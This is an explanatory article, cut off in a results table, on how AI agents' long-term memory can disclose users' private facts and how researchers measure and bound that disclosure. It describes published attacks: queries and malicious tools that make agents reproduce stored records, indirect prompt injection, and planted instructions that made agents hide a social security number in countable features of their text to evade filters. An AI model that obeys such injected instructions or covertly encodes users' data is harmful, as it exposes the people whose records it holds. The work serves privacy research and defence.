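# Limiting what an AI agent's long-term memory reveals to adversarial queries

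## Agent memory and the inference problem in databases

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks over several steps, calling software tools and reading the results. Many agents now have a long-term memory, which is a store of records about their users, kept outside the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and reused in later sessions. This memory saves users from repeating themselves, but it also creates a privacy problem, because anyone who can question the agent may work out what the records contain, sometimes without any single reply stating it. From the 1970s on, computer scientists and statisticians studied a similar problem in databases that answer questions about groups but must keep each individual's data confidential. Much of the work on protecting agent memory draws on their findings.

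### From conversation to record and back

A language model computes a reply from the text in its context window, which is the text it can process at once. A conversation from an earlier session has no effect on the reply unless other software adds it to that window. Memory software repeatedly writes records, retrieves some of them later, and puts them in the context window for the model to use when it responds.

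Mem0, a memory layer that developers build into their own agents, is a well-documented example. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first version writes memories. After each exchange, the software gives a language model the two newest messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and tells it to extract facts worth keeping, such as that the user is vegetarian and avoids dairy. For each fact, the software finds the ten existing records closest to it in meaning, and the model chooses whether to add the fact as a new record, use it to extend an old one, delete a record that it contradicts, or change nothing. When the user asks for dinner ideas some weeks later, the software retrieves the dietary record and gives it to the model with the question, so the model suggests meals without meat or dairy.

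Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalise the rest of the cycle in *PersistBench*. The store for a user u is a set of short text statements, M_u = {m_1, …, m_n}. When a new question q arrives, the software builds a prompt p = [M_u ‖ q], which is the statements followed by the question. The reply y is a random draw from the model's distribution over possible texts, y ~ f_θ(· | p). Putting the whole store in the prompt is the simplest design, and they report that many deployed assistants use it. A system with a retrieval step would replace M_u with a selection of records. In both designs, the probability of every possible reply depends on the records in the prompt, including records that the reply never mentions. This dependence makes personalisation possible, but it also means that replies can reveal information about those records.

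According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the company removed the update and delete operations from its memory system in April 2026 because overwriting had sometimes destroyed useful information. The system now keeps old facts when it adds new ones, so a user who moves from New York to San Francisco has both cities on record. It also saves things the agent itself said, such as a confirmation that it booked a flight. Answers improved on the company's benchmarks, but the change weakens privacy because queries can still retrieve outdated facts about the user.

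Two consumer assistants show the same cycle at scale. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with "saved memories", notes that it wrote mostly when a user asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes their replacement, a background process that goes through many past chats and synthesises an up-to-date account of the user. Once July is over, for example, the process turns "You're going to Singapore in July" into a statement about a past trip. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, and warns that the summary users can inspect may omit some of what the system draws on.

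Anthropic's Claude saves individual topics during the conversation, and the user can read, edit or delete them. It can also search old chats on request. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude does not store topics such as health, religion or politics by default, though users can switch these on. In both products, deleting a conversation can leave behind the memories the system made from it.

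### Who can question the agent

Here, a querier is anyone who can send questions or text to the agent and see its replies. The transcript is everything the querier sees over the whole interaction, including refusals and other signals. Some queriers see much more than others.

The user is the obvious observer and sees the most: the agent's replies, the list or summary of its memories, and often a note of which source shaped an answer. A personal assistant with a single user and no connections to anything else would have almost no other observers to consider.

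When an agent serves a group, other people can also query its memory. Claude Tag, an agent that works inside a team's Slack workspace, organizes its notes by channel rather than by person. Anthropic states that anyone in a channel can have it list everything it has saved there and can change the entries. The agent also keeps notes for the whole workspace. It can add to these from any public channel and reads them in all channels, so its replies to one person may draw on a conversation they weren't part of. If a public channel later becomes private, workspace notes already saved from it stay shared until an administrator removes them.

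Outside applications may also receive an agent's memories. When ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may share relevant parts of the conversation and, where permitted, "relevant existing memories", according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Tech Brew (2026) described an app from the grocery-delivery company Instacart that lets a user ask for a one-pot dinner recipe, find the ingredients at a usual shop and place the order without leaving the chat. Under a stricter arrangement, such an app would see only what the agent writes in reply to its requests.

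The least visible querier is someone who wrote a web page, email or shared document that the agent happens to read. That person can hide instructions in the text, a technique called indirect prompt injection. They don't see the agent's ordinary replies, so the attack succeeds only if the instructions also make the agent send data out, for example in a web request. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, adds that planted text can enter the agent's memory and take effect in a later session. It also cites experiments in which attackers got agents to reproduce stored records, some of them belonging to other users.

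In their survey, the decisive distinction among adversaries is whether they see only the final answer or also the steps leading to it. An agent that looks up restaurants first sends a query to a search engine, and OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use location or dietary preferences to refine such a query. The search provider then receives information from the agent's memory before the user sees the answer, and a filter on the final answer would miss this disclosure.

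### A curator who answers only in totals

The inference problem in databases is an older and simpler problem with the same structure. A statistical database lets users retrieve aggregate figures, such as counts and averages, about groups of people, while a curator must keep each person's data confidential. Census offices run such databases. A hospital may also run one as a secondary use of its patient records, which physicians can read in full while outside researchers get only statistics.

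Adam and Wortmann, in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (1989), used a hospital database to show how counts can reveal one patient's diagnosis. The database holds each patient's age, sex, employer, social security number and diagnosis. A malicious researcher, whom they call a snooper, wants Mr. X's diagnosis and already knows that he is 42 and works for the company ABC. The snooper first asks how many patients are male, aged 42 and employed by ABC, and the answer is 1. The snooper then asks how many patients meet those criteria and have been diagnosed with schizophrenia. If the answer is again 1, the snooper knows that Mr. X has that diagnosis.

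Both answers are legitimate statistics. The first contains nothing about anyone's health, and the second, taken alone, shows only that some man of that description has schizophrenia, when several men might fit it. Combined with what the snooper already knew, the two answers reveal one particular man's diagnosis. A second answer of 0 alone would have ruled out the diagnosis, so even an empty count can reveal information. This is the inference problem, in which a set of permitted answers implies a fact that the curator would never have released. The problem can arise without a computer. Adam and Wortmann cite a report that in 1963 the US Census Bureau supplied a statistical list of 188 Illinois doctors, divided so finely by category, specialty and area that a reader could identify individuals.

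How well a defence works depends on what the snooper already knows, which the curator can rarely find out, and on whether the data change. Adam and Wortmann warned that a constantly changing database is harder to protect, because a snooper can compare successive versions and learn from the differences. The same warning applies to an agent's memory, which changes with almost every conversation.

This work produced three kinds of defence. Query restriction uses a fixed rule to refuse whole classes of questions, such as those that cover fewer than a minimum number of people. Query auditing keeps a history of questions and answers and uses it to decide whether to answer each new question. The third kind adds random noise to what the database releases. Its modern form, differential privacy, calibrates the noise so that any output is nearly as likely whether or not any one person's record is in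 the database.

### The meal-planning application

*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) applies the inference problem to agents. The paper proposes a differentially private interface between the memory and the model, but its example is useful well beyond that proposal. A meal-planning application gets personalised advice by sending requests to a user's personal agent, whose memory reflects that the user has diabetes. The application is not allowed to ask whether the user has diabetes and has no access to the memory store. It asks for a quick breakfast, lunches for the week and something to bring to a party, and the replies keep suggesting blood-sugar-conscious food. None of the replies mentions a diagnosis, but after enough of them the application can infer that the user probably has diabetes.

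An example with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen. Suppose one user in ten has diabetes, and the agent gives blood-sugar-conscious advice in 60 per cent of its replies when the store points to diabetes and in 20 per cent when it does not, since many other people avoid sugar. Each reply with that advice then triples the odds that the user has diabetes. The application starts at odds of 1 to 9. If the replies vary independently, four such replies in a row bring the odds to 81 to 9, a probability of 90 per cent. A reply without the advice halves the odds, so a mixed run takes longer, but over a long enough run the evidence still favours the correct answer.

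This scenario is only slightly ahead of current products. In ChatGPT, the assistant mostly calls the app rather than the reverse, but a request for low-sugar recipes is evidence about the user whichever party sends it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a benign version of the same case, in which a user has switched on sensitive topics and Claude takes their gluten allergy into account when it suggests recipes for the week. The user chose this, but a third party who reads the recipes could infer the allergy.

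### Where an agent's memory differs from a statistical database

The resemblance is close enough for the old results to be worth knowing. Four differences decide how far they carry over.

**Answers are free text.** A statistical database returns numbers, which a curator can easily make slightly wrong, for example by reporting 412 patients instead of 409. There is no equally obvious way to make a paragraph about dinner slightly wrong. Text can also reveal a stored fact in more ways, through what a reply recommends, leaves out or brings up unprompted. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on cases where memories from one part of a user's life had no bearing on the question, and these memories inappropriately intruded on the median model's replies in 53 per cent of cases. They had searched for cases that provoke this, so the figure doesn't estimate everyday behaviour, but it does show that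 a question about one subject can draw out traces of another.

**An agent's memory can be queried in free-form language.** Adam and Wortmann's snooper had to write formulas that join attributes with AND, OR and NOT. The curator can work out from such a formula exactly which records it covers, count them, and compare them with those covered by earlier queries. The curator can't do this for "Plan my dinners for next week", because the records it touches depend on the retrieval software and on what the store contains. A querier can also rephrase the request in any number of ways, or replace it with an instruction.

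**The store often concerns one person.** A count over ten thousand patients obscures each individual, and a minimum group size for queries works because the data covers many people. In the store that Kim and colleagues consider, every record belongs to the same user, so a rule against questions that cover fewer than, say, five people would forbid all questions. Shared agents like Claude Tag are closer to the traditional database setting, but their notes are still specific statements, and nobody expects averages from them.

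The useful answer from an assistant is often a specific fact. Researchers who use a statistical database want to know about groups, so blurring individual records does little harm to their work. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes standing at the counter of a tyre shop without knowing the family car's number plate, which Google's assistant then found in a photo. Adding even a little noise to the plate number would have made it useless. The hospital could give physicians everything and researchers only totals because the two groups needed different things. The meal-planning application, however, needs to give advice that suits one person with diabetes, and advice that suits that person well is itself evidence of the diagnosis.

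## What counts as disclosure and how it is measured

A disclosure happens when a querier learns something protected, whether the agent states it or the querier infers it. A definition limited to stated facts would leave out the hardest cases, such as the meal-planning application that inferred a diabetes diagnosis with fair confidence without being told. Researchers study three kinds of disclosure.

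Extraction is getting the agent to reproduce stored records, as when the application obtains the line "User has type 2 diabetes, diagnosed in March". Membership inference is finding out whether a particular record is in the store, as when the application already has that line, perhaps from a stolen file, and tests whether this user's agent holds it. Attribute inference is working out a protected fact from answers that don't state it, such as concluding from a month of recipes that the user has diabetes. An agent that never repeats a record word for word would prevent extraction, but its recipes could still reveal the diagnosis.

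### Getting the agent to repeat its records

Extraction is the easiest kind to measure, because a researcher can compare the agent's output with the store line by line. Chen, Pang and Wang (2026), in *MRMMIA*, credit the first study of extraction from agent memory to Wang and colleagues, whose attack, MEXTRA, dates from 2025. MEXTRA targeted an agent that answers questions about electronic health records and a shopping agent, both of which kept past users' requests as worked examples for later tasks. The attacker was an ordinary user who could only send queries. Each query steered the retrieval software towards part of the store and told the agent to output whatever the software had retrieved. With 30 queries against 200 stored requests, the attack recovered 50 from the health-records agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

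The yield depended on how the developers had set up the memory. Retrieval depth is the number of records the software puts in the prompt for each query, and a greater depth exposed more records. It also caps the total, since 30 queries at a depth of four can expose at most 120 records, however well the attacker words the queries. The same number of queries exposed more records from a larger store, because different queries were less likely to retrieve the same ones.

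An attacker can waste fewer queries by learning from the replies. In *ADAM*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) estimate what kinds of data the store contains and use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to choose the next query. They report success rates of up to 100 per cent. *ALDEN* (2026) describes a similar attack on document collections, in which the attacker starts with topics sampled from public data, then takes keywords from each reply and updates an estimate of how common each topic is before writing another query. Wizwand's *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)*, a compilation of published results, lists scores of 82 for ADAM and 54 for MEXTRA on the health-records agent with the same language model. The site's column labels are garbled, but the scores appear to be counts of records out of a possible 90.

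MEXTRA works only where several users share a memory store. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 block this kind of attack by tying each user's memory to a separate identifier. This protects users from one another but not from malicious tools, which can answer an agent's request with hidden instructions that make the agent retrieve more records and pass them on. In the paper's simulations with agents built on GPT-5-mini, this attack extracted 80 per cent of the records when users could trigger the tool without limit, and 47 per cent after only 20 triggers.

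### Testing whether a record is in the store

For membership inference, Chen and colleagues count a statement as a member only if the store contains exactly that statement. The attacker has the statement and can talk to an agent that reads the store. One language model writes five questions about details of the statement, such as a date or the name of a shop, and each question also asks the agent what its answer is based on. Another model scores how closely the replies match the statement. If the average score passes a threshold, the attacker concludes that the store contains the statement.

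They tested this on two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, writing the replies. When they set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of absent statements were wrongly flagged as stored, the attack identified between 45 and 91 per cent of the stored statements, depending on the memory system and the set of conversations. How much a positive result reveals about one person depends on how likely the attacker already thought the record was. On one dataset, the attack caught 72 per cent of the statements stored in Mem0. At that rate, a positive result raises the attacker's estimate that a statement is stored from 1 per cent to about 42 per cent, or from 50 per cent to nearly 99.

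Without a request for the basis of each answer, the share of stored statements identified at the 1 per cent threshold fell to zero, because the agent could often guess facts it had no record of. In one example, the store recorded that a credit card app sends out special offers and that the user can check a balance in it, but not that the user relies on the app for offers. The agent answered a direct question as if that were recorded too. When also asked for its grounds, it said that the user "likely" received offers that way, which showed that it had no record of the fact.

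Chen and colleagues treat a correct guess of this kind as noise that the attacker must filter out. But it may harm the user as much as revealing a stored record would, since the querier learns the fact either way. Low membership inference scores are therefore poor evidence that the facts themselves are safe.

As a simple defence, Chen and colleagues also instructed the agent not to reveal, confirm or deny specific memories. On Mem0, the detection rate dropped from 72 to 69 per cent.

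### Secrets in harmless-looking output

Instructions of this kind can even make a secret easier to recover. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it private. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then made innocuous requests and trained a small language model to guess the secret from the output. Asking for lists of random numbers with as many digits as the secret worked best. With their best settings, they recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and recovered four-digit secrets in full 82 per cent of the time from Opus and 44 per cent from Gemini. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable when the secret had four or more digits.

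They propose that a model told to protect a number avoids producing it, and that this suppression distorts the output in a way that depends on the number. Several results fit this explanation. When the prompt contained other numbers of the same length, the attacker could recover only the protected one. On Opus, a one-line request for privacy left the attacker's accuracy at 5 per cent per digit, no better than guessing, while a long, emphatic confidentiality policy raised it to 64 per cent. Models that suppressed more also leaked more, although this correlation comes mostly from the gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones.

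The same researchers tested memories of the kind a personal assistant keeps, such as a health condition or a financial event. They gave Opus random selections from one fictional user's profile, had it carry out routine tasks, and trained a classifier to tell which of 15 facts had been in the prompt. The classifier flagged 64 per cent of the facts that were present and 32 per cent of those that were absent. A language model that looked only for facts stated in Opus's output flagged 8 per cent of those present and 2 per cent of those absent. At a threshold that also gave a 2 per cent false alarm rate, the classifier found 14 per cent of the facts present. Its flags are weak evidence about any one fact, and the results come from a single profile, but some of the facts it detected never appeared in the output.

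Stories can also leak secrets. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave five leading models a secret word and asked each for a story. The word never appeared, but its theme affected the setting and imagery. A second model was shown two stories and asked which one went with the word. It chose correctly up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models tended to tell the same few jokes whatever the secret was.

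These results show a limit of filters that check whether a reply states or implies the protected fact. A list of random numbers does neither, so the filter passes it, as designed. The information lies in how this list differs from those the model would have written with another secret, and inspecting a single text can't show that. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) demonstrates this with an especially strict filter, which removed every output that contained the secret four-digit PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number one digit away from it. An attacker with a copy of the model's weights could still compute how probable the remaining outputs were under each of the 10,000 candidate PINs and identify the right one.

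The attacks need favourable conditions. Fairoze and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the same model beforehand and knows the length of the secret, and that the prompt singles out the protected value. Open-ended requests and longer conversations revealed almost nothing about the digits. But an attacker who can plant instructions in the agent's input does not have to rely on accidental patterns. In a separate experiment, the researchers made personal agents encode a nine-digit social security number in a countable feature of their text, and recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini. Opus usually also wrote the number in plain text, where a filter could have caught it, but Gemini never did.

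### Bounding what a transcript can reveal

If no filter can recognise every leak, an alternative is to limit the total information in the transcript, whatever form it takes. This requires a measure. Min-entropy leakage compares the querier's chance of guessing a secret in one try before and after seeing the transcript. For a secret x and a transcript y, the definition has three steps:

- Before: V₀ = maxₓ P(x), the probability of the likeliest secret.
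- After: V₁ = Σ_y maxₓ P(x)·P(y | x), the average chance of success for a querier who makes the best guess for each transcript.
- Leakage: L = log₂(V₁ / V₀), in bits. Each bit doubles the chance of a correct guess.

Smith proposed this measure in 2009 because the usual one, Shannon entropy, can mislead when an attacker has only one guess, as *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) recounts. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) gives an example with a 64-bit secret. One program reveals the entire secret about one time in eight. A second always reveals the last 9 bits and leaves the other 55 unknown. By Shannon entropy, the second program leaks more, yet a single guess made after it runs is correct with probability 2⁻⁵⁵, compared with more than one time in eight for the first.

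Counting the possible answers to a querier's questions gives a bound on min-entropy leakage. Suppose the secret is a four-digit code and all 10,000 codes are equally likely, so a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/10,000. If the querier first asks t yes-or-no questions, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers, there are at most 2^t possible sequences of answers. The querier makes one best guess for each sequence, so at most 2^t different codes can be guessed correctly, and the chance of success is at most 2^t/10,000. With ten answers, the bound is 1,024/10,000, or about 10 per cent. With fourteen, 2^t exceeds 10,000, so the bound no longer limits the chance of success.

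The count must include everything the querier sees. If the agent can refuse as well as answer yes or no, each question has three possible outcomes, and ten questions allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 transcripts, more than enough to identify every code. The bound is also an average over codes. Asking whether the code is 4071 usually reveals very little, but a yes reveals the whole code.

Min-entropy leakage has a more serious weakness for a yes-or-no fact like a diagnosis, because it is zero unless a reply can change the best guess. In the invented figures for the meal-planning application, the best guess before any reply is "no diabetes", which is right 90 per cent of the time. One reply with blood-sugar-conscious advice raises the probability of diabetes from 10 to 25 per cent, an increase that could matter a great deal to an insurer. But "no diabetes" is still the best guess whichever reply arrives,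 so the overall success rate stays at 90 per cent and the leakage is zero. Even full disclosure of the diagnosis would count as only log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits.

*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes a generalisation, g-leakage, that addresses this. It replaces the single guess with a gain function, which specifies how much each possible guess is worth to the attacker. A gain function can reward a partly correct guess or allow several attempts, and one could be written for an insurer that acts on mere suspicion. Someone still has to choose the function, and a store of different facts would need many functions.

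The counting bound is nearly useless for free text. Suppose a model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,000. One token then has more possible values than there are four-digit codes, so the bound permits complete disclosure in a single token. For a reply of 100 tokens, the ceiling is about 1,560 bits, while the code contains only 13.3. A reply that would be the same for every code reveals nothing, but its ceiling is the same as that of an equally long reply that spells out the code. The bound is useful when the agent can give only a few different replies. An agent restricted to eight fixed answers reveals at most three bits each time, so after three replies a guess at the code succeeds at most 512 times in 10,000.

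### A sequence of individually safe answers

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to bound what a series of acceptable answers from a language model reveals in combination. It deals with dangerous knowledge rather than personal memories, but the problem has the same form. The paper distinguishes an attacker who wants the model to produce a forbidden text from an "inferential adversary", who only wants the answer to a forbidden question and doesn't care which permitted replies supply it.

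To show that the difference matters, they had a small model split forbidden multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry into harmless-looking parts, put these to a larger model behind a safety filter, and combine the replies. They scored each attack by how much it changed the probability the small model assigned to the correct answer, using p′·log(p′/p), where p is the probability before the attack and p′ the probability after. With natural logarithms, a rise from 25 to 90 per cent scores about 1.15. On the biology questions, splitting scored 0.95 on average with one of the small models, against 0.43 for an automated method that tries to trick the larger model into answering outright. Splitting also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. The advantage was not statistically significant in every comparison.

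Their proposed guarantee, information censorship, limits the expected value of this score to ε over k interactions, for the worst choice of queries and any starting belief in a specified set. This ε measures information, unlike the ε of differential privacy. If each answer on its own leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them, which is zero under certain assumptions. One mechanism that meets the limit returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak.

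This makes the agent less useful to honest users. Suppose the worst single answer leaks 0.5, the provider will tolerate a total of 1 over 20 questions, and the dependence term is zero. Each answer may then leak 0.05, so t is 0.1 and nine in ten replies are empty. An attacker who asks the same question 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting the real answer at least once. The bound still holds because it allows for all 20 attempts, but an honest user also has to ask ten times on average to get one reply. Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general version of this trade-off for users who want information close to what the provider must protect. Setting t is also difficult in practice, because it requires knowing the most that any answer to any possible prompt could leak, and nobody can search every possible free-text prompt.

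Later work has focused on how answers depend on one another. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) compares two ways of adding noise. If the agent adds fresh noise each time it answers, every repeated question gives the attacker another independent observation of the same value. If it adds noise once and computes all later answers from the noisy value, repetition reveals nothing more. Lahjouji and Colaco found only one class of mechanism, information-flow control, that covers both leakage through combined answers and inference across sessions, where facts from separate conversations reveal something together. Information-flow control attaches labels to each piece of data, which follow it through the computation and restrict where it may go.

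Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, showed that a system cannot be modeled as a simple noisy channel from secret to output when secrets and outputs alternate and influence one another. The analysis then needs a channel with memory and feedback. This applies to an agent that writes new records while it is being questioned.

### Measured attacks and worst-case bounds

A successful attack shows that a system leaks at least that much to that attacker, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because a better attacker may succeed. On one of Chen and colleagues' datasets, asking Mem0 directly about a statement identified none of the stored statements at the 1 per cent threshold, while their own method identified 72 per cent. Testing only with direct questions would have made the same store appear safe.

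More trials of a weak attack don't measure the risk from a different attack. If the 160 refusals that Fairoze and colleagues recorded were a random sample of direct requests, we could be 95 per cent confident that such requests succeed less than 2 per cent of the time. We still wouldn't know the success rate of requests for random numbers, which did reveal the secrets. An average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed across records. An extraction rate of 1 per cent could mean that every record has a 1 per cent chance of exposure, or that one record in a hundred is extracted every time.

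A worst-case bound covers every querier within its assumptions, including those who use methods not yet invented. But those assumptions must match the deployment. A bound on the wording of replies, for example, doesn't cover the agent's web requests or the time it takes to answer. A bound can also be correct but too loose to help, like the counting bound for free text. Information censorship takes the worst case over queries but limits only the expected leakage, so an occasional reply can still reveal a great deal. Differential privacy is stricter because it limits how far any transcript can shift the odds between two adjacent stores.

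## Sensitive facts that appear only when records are combined

In the experiments so far, the protected fact was somewhere in the agent's memory or prompt, even when no reply repeated it. An agent can also disclose a fact that no record contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment and, in another session, mentions the programme code for the booking. In a later session, the user comes across a public directory entry explaining that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. The agent now has three pieces of information that are harmless alone but together show that this user will attend counselling at that clinic on that date. If the user then asks for a packing list for the next appointment, the agent may mention all of this, although a packing list doesn't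 need it.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, give an exact definition of this kind of inference. They wrote it for the outputs of software tools, but it fits memory records equally well. Let O = {o₁, …, oₙ} be the pieces of information the agent has, and let S be a conclusion about the user. The definition has three conditions:

- S is sensitive.
- No single piece oᵢ supports S.
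- Some set of two or more pieces from O supports S.

"Supports" is weaker here than logical proof. It means that someone with those pieces would accept S with high confidence.

### Linkage before language models

Designers of secure databases recognised this pattern decades ago. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues call it data association in *NCSC Technical Report*. For example, an organisation may be willing to show a list of its employees and a list of the salaries it pays, but not which employee earns which salary.

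The best-known demonstration combined medical records with a voter list. A Massachusetts agency that buys health insurance for state employees gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 employees and relatives, without their names. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, describes paying twenty dollars for the Cambridge voter list and matching it to those records by postcode, birth date and sex, which both files contained. Six people on the voter list shared the birth date of the state's governor, William Weld. Three were men, and only one of them lived in Weld's postcode, so Sweeney could pick out his medical record. Attributes that can single someone out in this way, without naming them, form a quasi-identifier.

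Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, objects that the voter list covered only about 55 per cent of the city's residents, so an unlisted man could have had the same birthday and postcode as Weld. From census counts, Barth-Jones estimates a 62 per cent chance that Weld was the only man of his age who matched on both. News coverage of Weld's collapse at a public event and his night in hospital made the match reliable. The objection weakens the claim that anyone could be identified this easily, but that uncertainty gives less protection in an agent's personal memory, because the records mostly concern one user and the querier often knows who that is.

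Language models have also made linkage easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched pseudonymous profiles using ordinary text, whereas earlier attacks needed structured tables. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. Given two slightly altered ratings from one person, GPT-5 picked the right user out of 1,000 in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for Claude 4.5 and 56 to 60 per cent for the original purpose-built algorithm. In a second experiment, the models received two small tables with exactly one person in common and a routine request for analysis that did not ask who the person was. Claude 4.5 still matched that person's records in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5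 did so in up to 25 per cent.

### Why a check at writing time misses the problem

A developer might have a model inspect each new record and discard anything sensitive before it enters the store. That check would let through the appointment date, the programme code and the directory entry. Yang and colleagues point out that the records and tasks that later make a clue sensitive don't yet exist when the agent writes it down.

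A more careful check would compare each new record with everything already in the store. It could detect a sensitive combination when the last piece arrives, but that piece may be the appointment date, which the user asked the agent to remember. The last piece may also never enter the store, since anyone can look up the code in a public directory.

Releases that each pass a formal privacy test can still single out a person when combined. Sweeney's test, k-anonymity, requires every combination of quasi-identifier values in a table to appear at least k times. In one of Sweeney's examples, two versions of a small medical table both pass with k = 2. The first lists a patient with hypertension as a woman born in 1965, hiding her race and the last digit of her postcode. The second lists a patient with hypertension as a white person born in the 1960s, with the full postcode but no sex. Each version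 contains only one patient with hypertension, so a reader can match the two rows and learn that she is a white woman born in 1965, along with her full postcode, a description that fits one woman. Sweeney's remedy is to assume, before each new release, that the recipient will match it against everything released earlier. The equivalent for an agent is query auditing, which could catch a question whose answer would reveal a sensitive fact when combined with earlier answers.

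Memory software also joins records on purpose. *MEMOIR* (2026), a design for agent memory, instructs the model to extract facts "that require connecting information across multiple entries", among others. A later check could at least detect a merged record about counselling at a named clinic. If the pieces stay separate until the retrieval software puts them in one prompt, the model joins them while composing its reply, after all the checks on what is written to memory have finished.

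### The MemJoin benchmark

To measure how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built MemJoin, a set of 288 synthetic cases. Each has four or five past sessions, an ordinary later task, and a sensitive relation that links the user to a service, a place and a date. In one case, the first session defines "Wickerway Circuit" as a repayment schedule for rent arrears at a neighbourhood centre. The second links the user's next payment date to a "post-renewal sequence", the third links that sequence to Wickerway Circuit, and the fourth gives the date. The user later asks for a message to the letting office about changing a payment date. The message doesn't need to mention arrears or the centre.

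Three language models checked every case. All three had to find each session insufficient on its own, and at least two had to recover the whole relation from the full history. When the researchers then broke one of the references between sessions, none of the models could recover the relation. This shows that the relation depended on the connection between sessions, not on one revealing phrase.

The researchers ran six memory systems on the cases. Mem0 extracts facts, and LangMem works similarly. A-Mem keeps linked notes, MemGPT arranges memory in a hierarchy, MemoryBank stores conversations with summaries, and SimpleMem compresses conversations into short records. Each system started empty, read the sessions in order, and retrieved at most five items for the later task. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, then wrote the answer, with a short instruction not to include private facts that the task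 didn't need.

An answer counted as a disclosure only if it linked the user to the service and gave both the place and the date, so an answer that revealed the user's rent arrears but left out the date didn't count. The researchers ran each case three times and counted it if at least two answers met this standard. A-Mem disclosed the relation in 13.9 per cent of cases, MemGPT in 11.1, Mem0 and SimpleMem in 9.4, MemoryBank in 8.7 and LangMem in 5.9. The figure was 22.9 per cent when the model had the full history instead, and zero when it had no history.

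Language models also judged the answers. Yang and colleagues report that at least two of the three judges chose the same level on a five-level scale of disclosure for 99 per cent of answers. At least two also agreed on every yes-or-no disclosure label, but with three judges that is guaranteed. The researchers had not yet had people check the judgements systematically.

A memory system can have a low disclosure rate because it failed to store or retrieve information. LangMem's store contained the service, place and date in only 60 per cent of runs. Mem0 and SimpleMem stored all three almost every time but often failed to retrieve them together. When the model received their whole stores, disclosure rose from 9.4 to 14.6 per cent for Mem0 and to 17.7 per cent for SimpleMem. Developers normally try to improve retrieval, which would probably make these systems disclose more.

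Memory can also make disclosure more likely in some cases. For each system, between 1 and 15 cases led to disclosure from the retrieved records but not from the full history. The full history is therefore a useful comparison, but not an upper limit on disclosure.

### Same values, fewer connections

A-Mem and MemGPT delivered the service, place and date to the model in every run, yet the model disclosed far less than it did with the full history, so lost information can't explain their results. Yang and colleagues suspected that the model also needed clues that the records concerned the same person. To test this, they replaced names and identifier prefixes that appeared in several records with labels unique to each clause, then compared answers before and after the change in 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained visible.

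Disclosure fell from 15.0 to 1.9 per cent with MemGPT, from 16.4 to 7.7 per cent with A-Mem, and from 25.6 to 8.7 per cent when the model received the original messages as separate items. A repeated name or code links records within a single memory, just as birth date and postcode do in Sweeney's linkage. A privacy test that only searches the prompt for sensitive values would have given the same result before and after the change.

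The edit probably also made the model refuse more often, which may explain some of the fall in disclosure. With MemGPT, refusals on tasks that asked for specific content rose from 13.6 to 24.5 per cent across the full benchmark.

### Five interventions and their effect on the task

Yang and colleagues tried this edit and four other defences on A-Mem and MemGPT. The table shows the percentage of cases with disclosure and the percentage in which the agent completed the task, before and after each change.

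| Intervention | A-Mem: disclosure | A-Mem: completion | MemGPT: disclosure | MemGPT: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy instruction | 13.9 → 13.2 | 20.2 → 20.2 | 11.1 → 5.9 | 18.1 → 20.9 |
| Masking personal values | 13.9 → 0.0 | 20.2 → 5.2 | 11.1 → 0.0 | 18.1 → 7.0 |
| Removing shared identifiers | 13.9 → 5.6 | 20.2 → 19.2 | 11.1 → 1.4 | 18.1 → 20.6 |
| Keeping only the first retrieved record | 13.9 → 0.0 | 20.1 → 13.2 | 11.1 → 0.0 | 18.1 → 16.0 |
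| Filtering the output | 13.9 → 0.0 | 20.1 → 27.8 | 11.1 → 0.3 | 18.1 → 28.1 |

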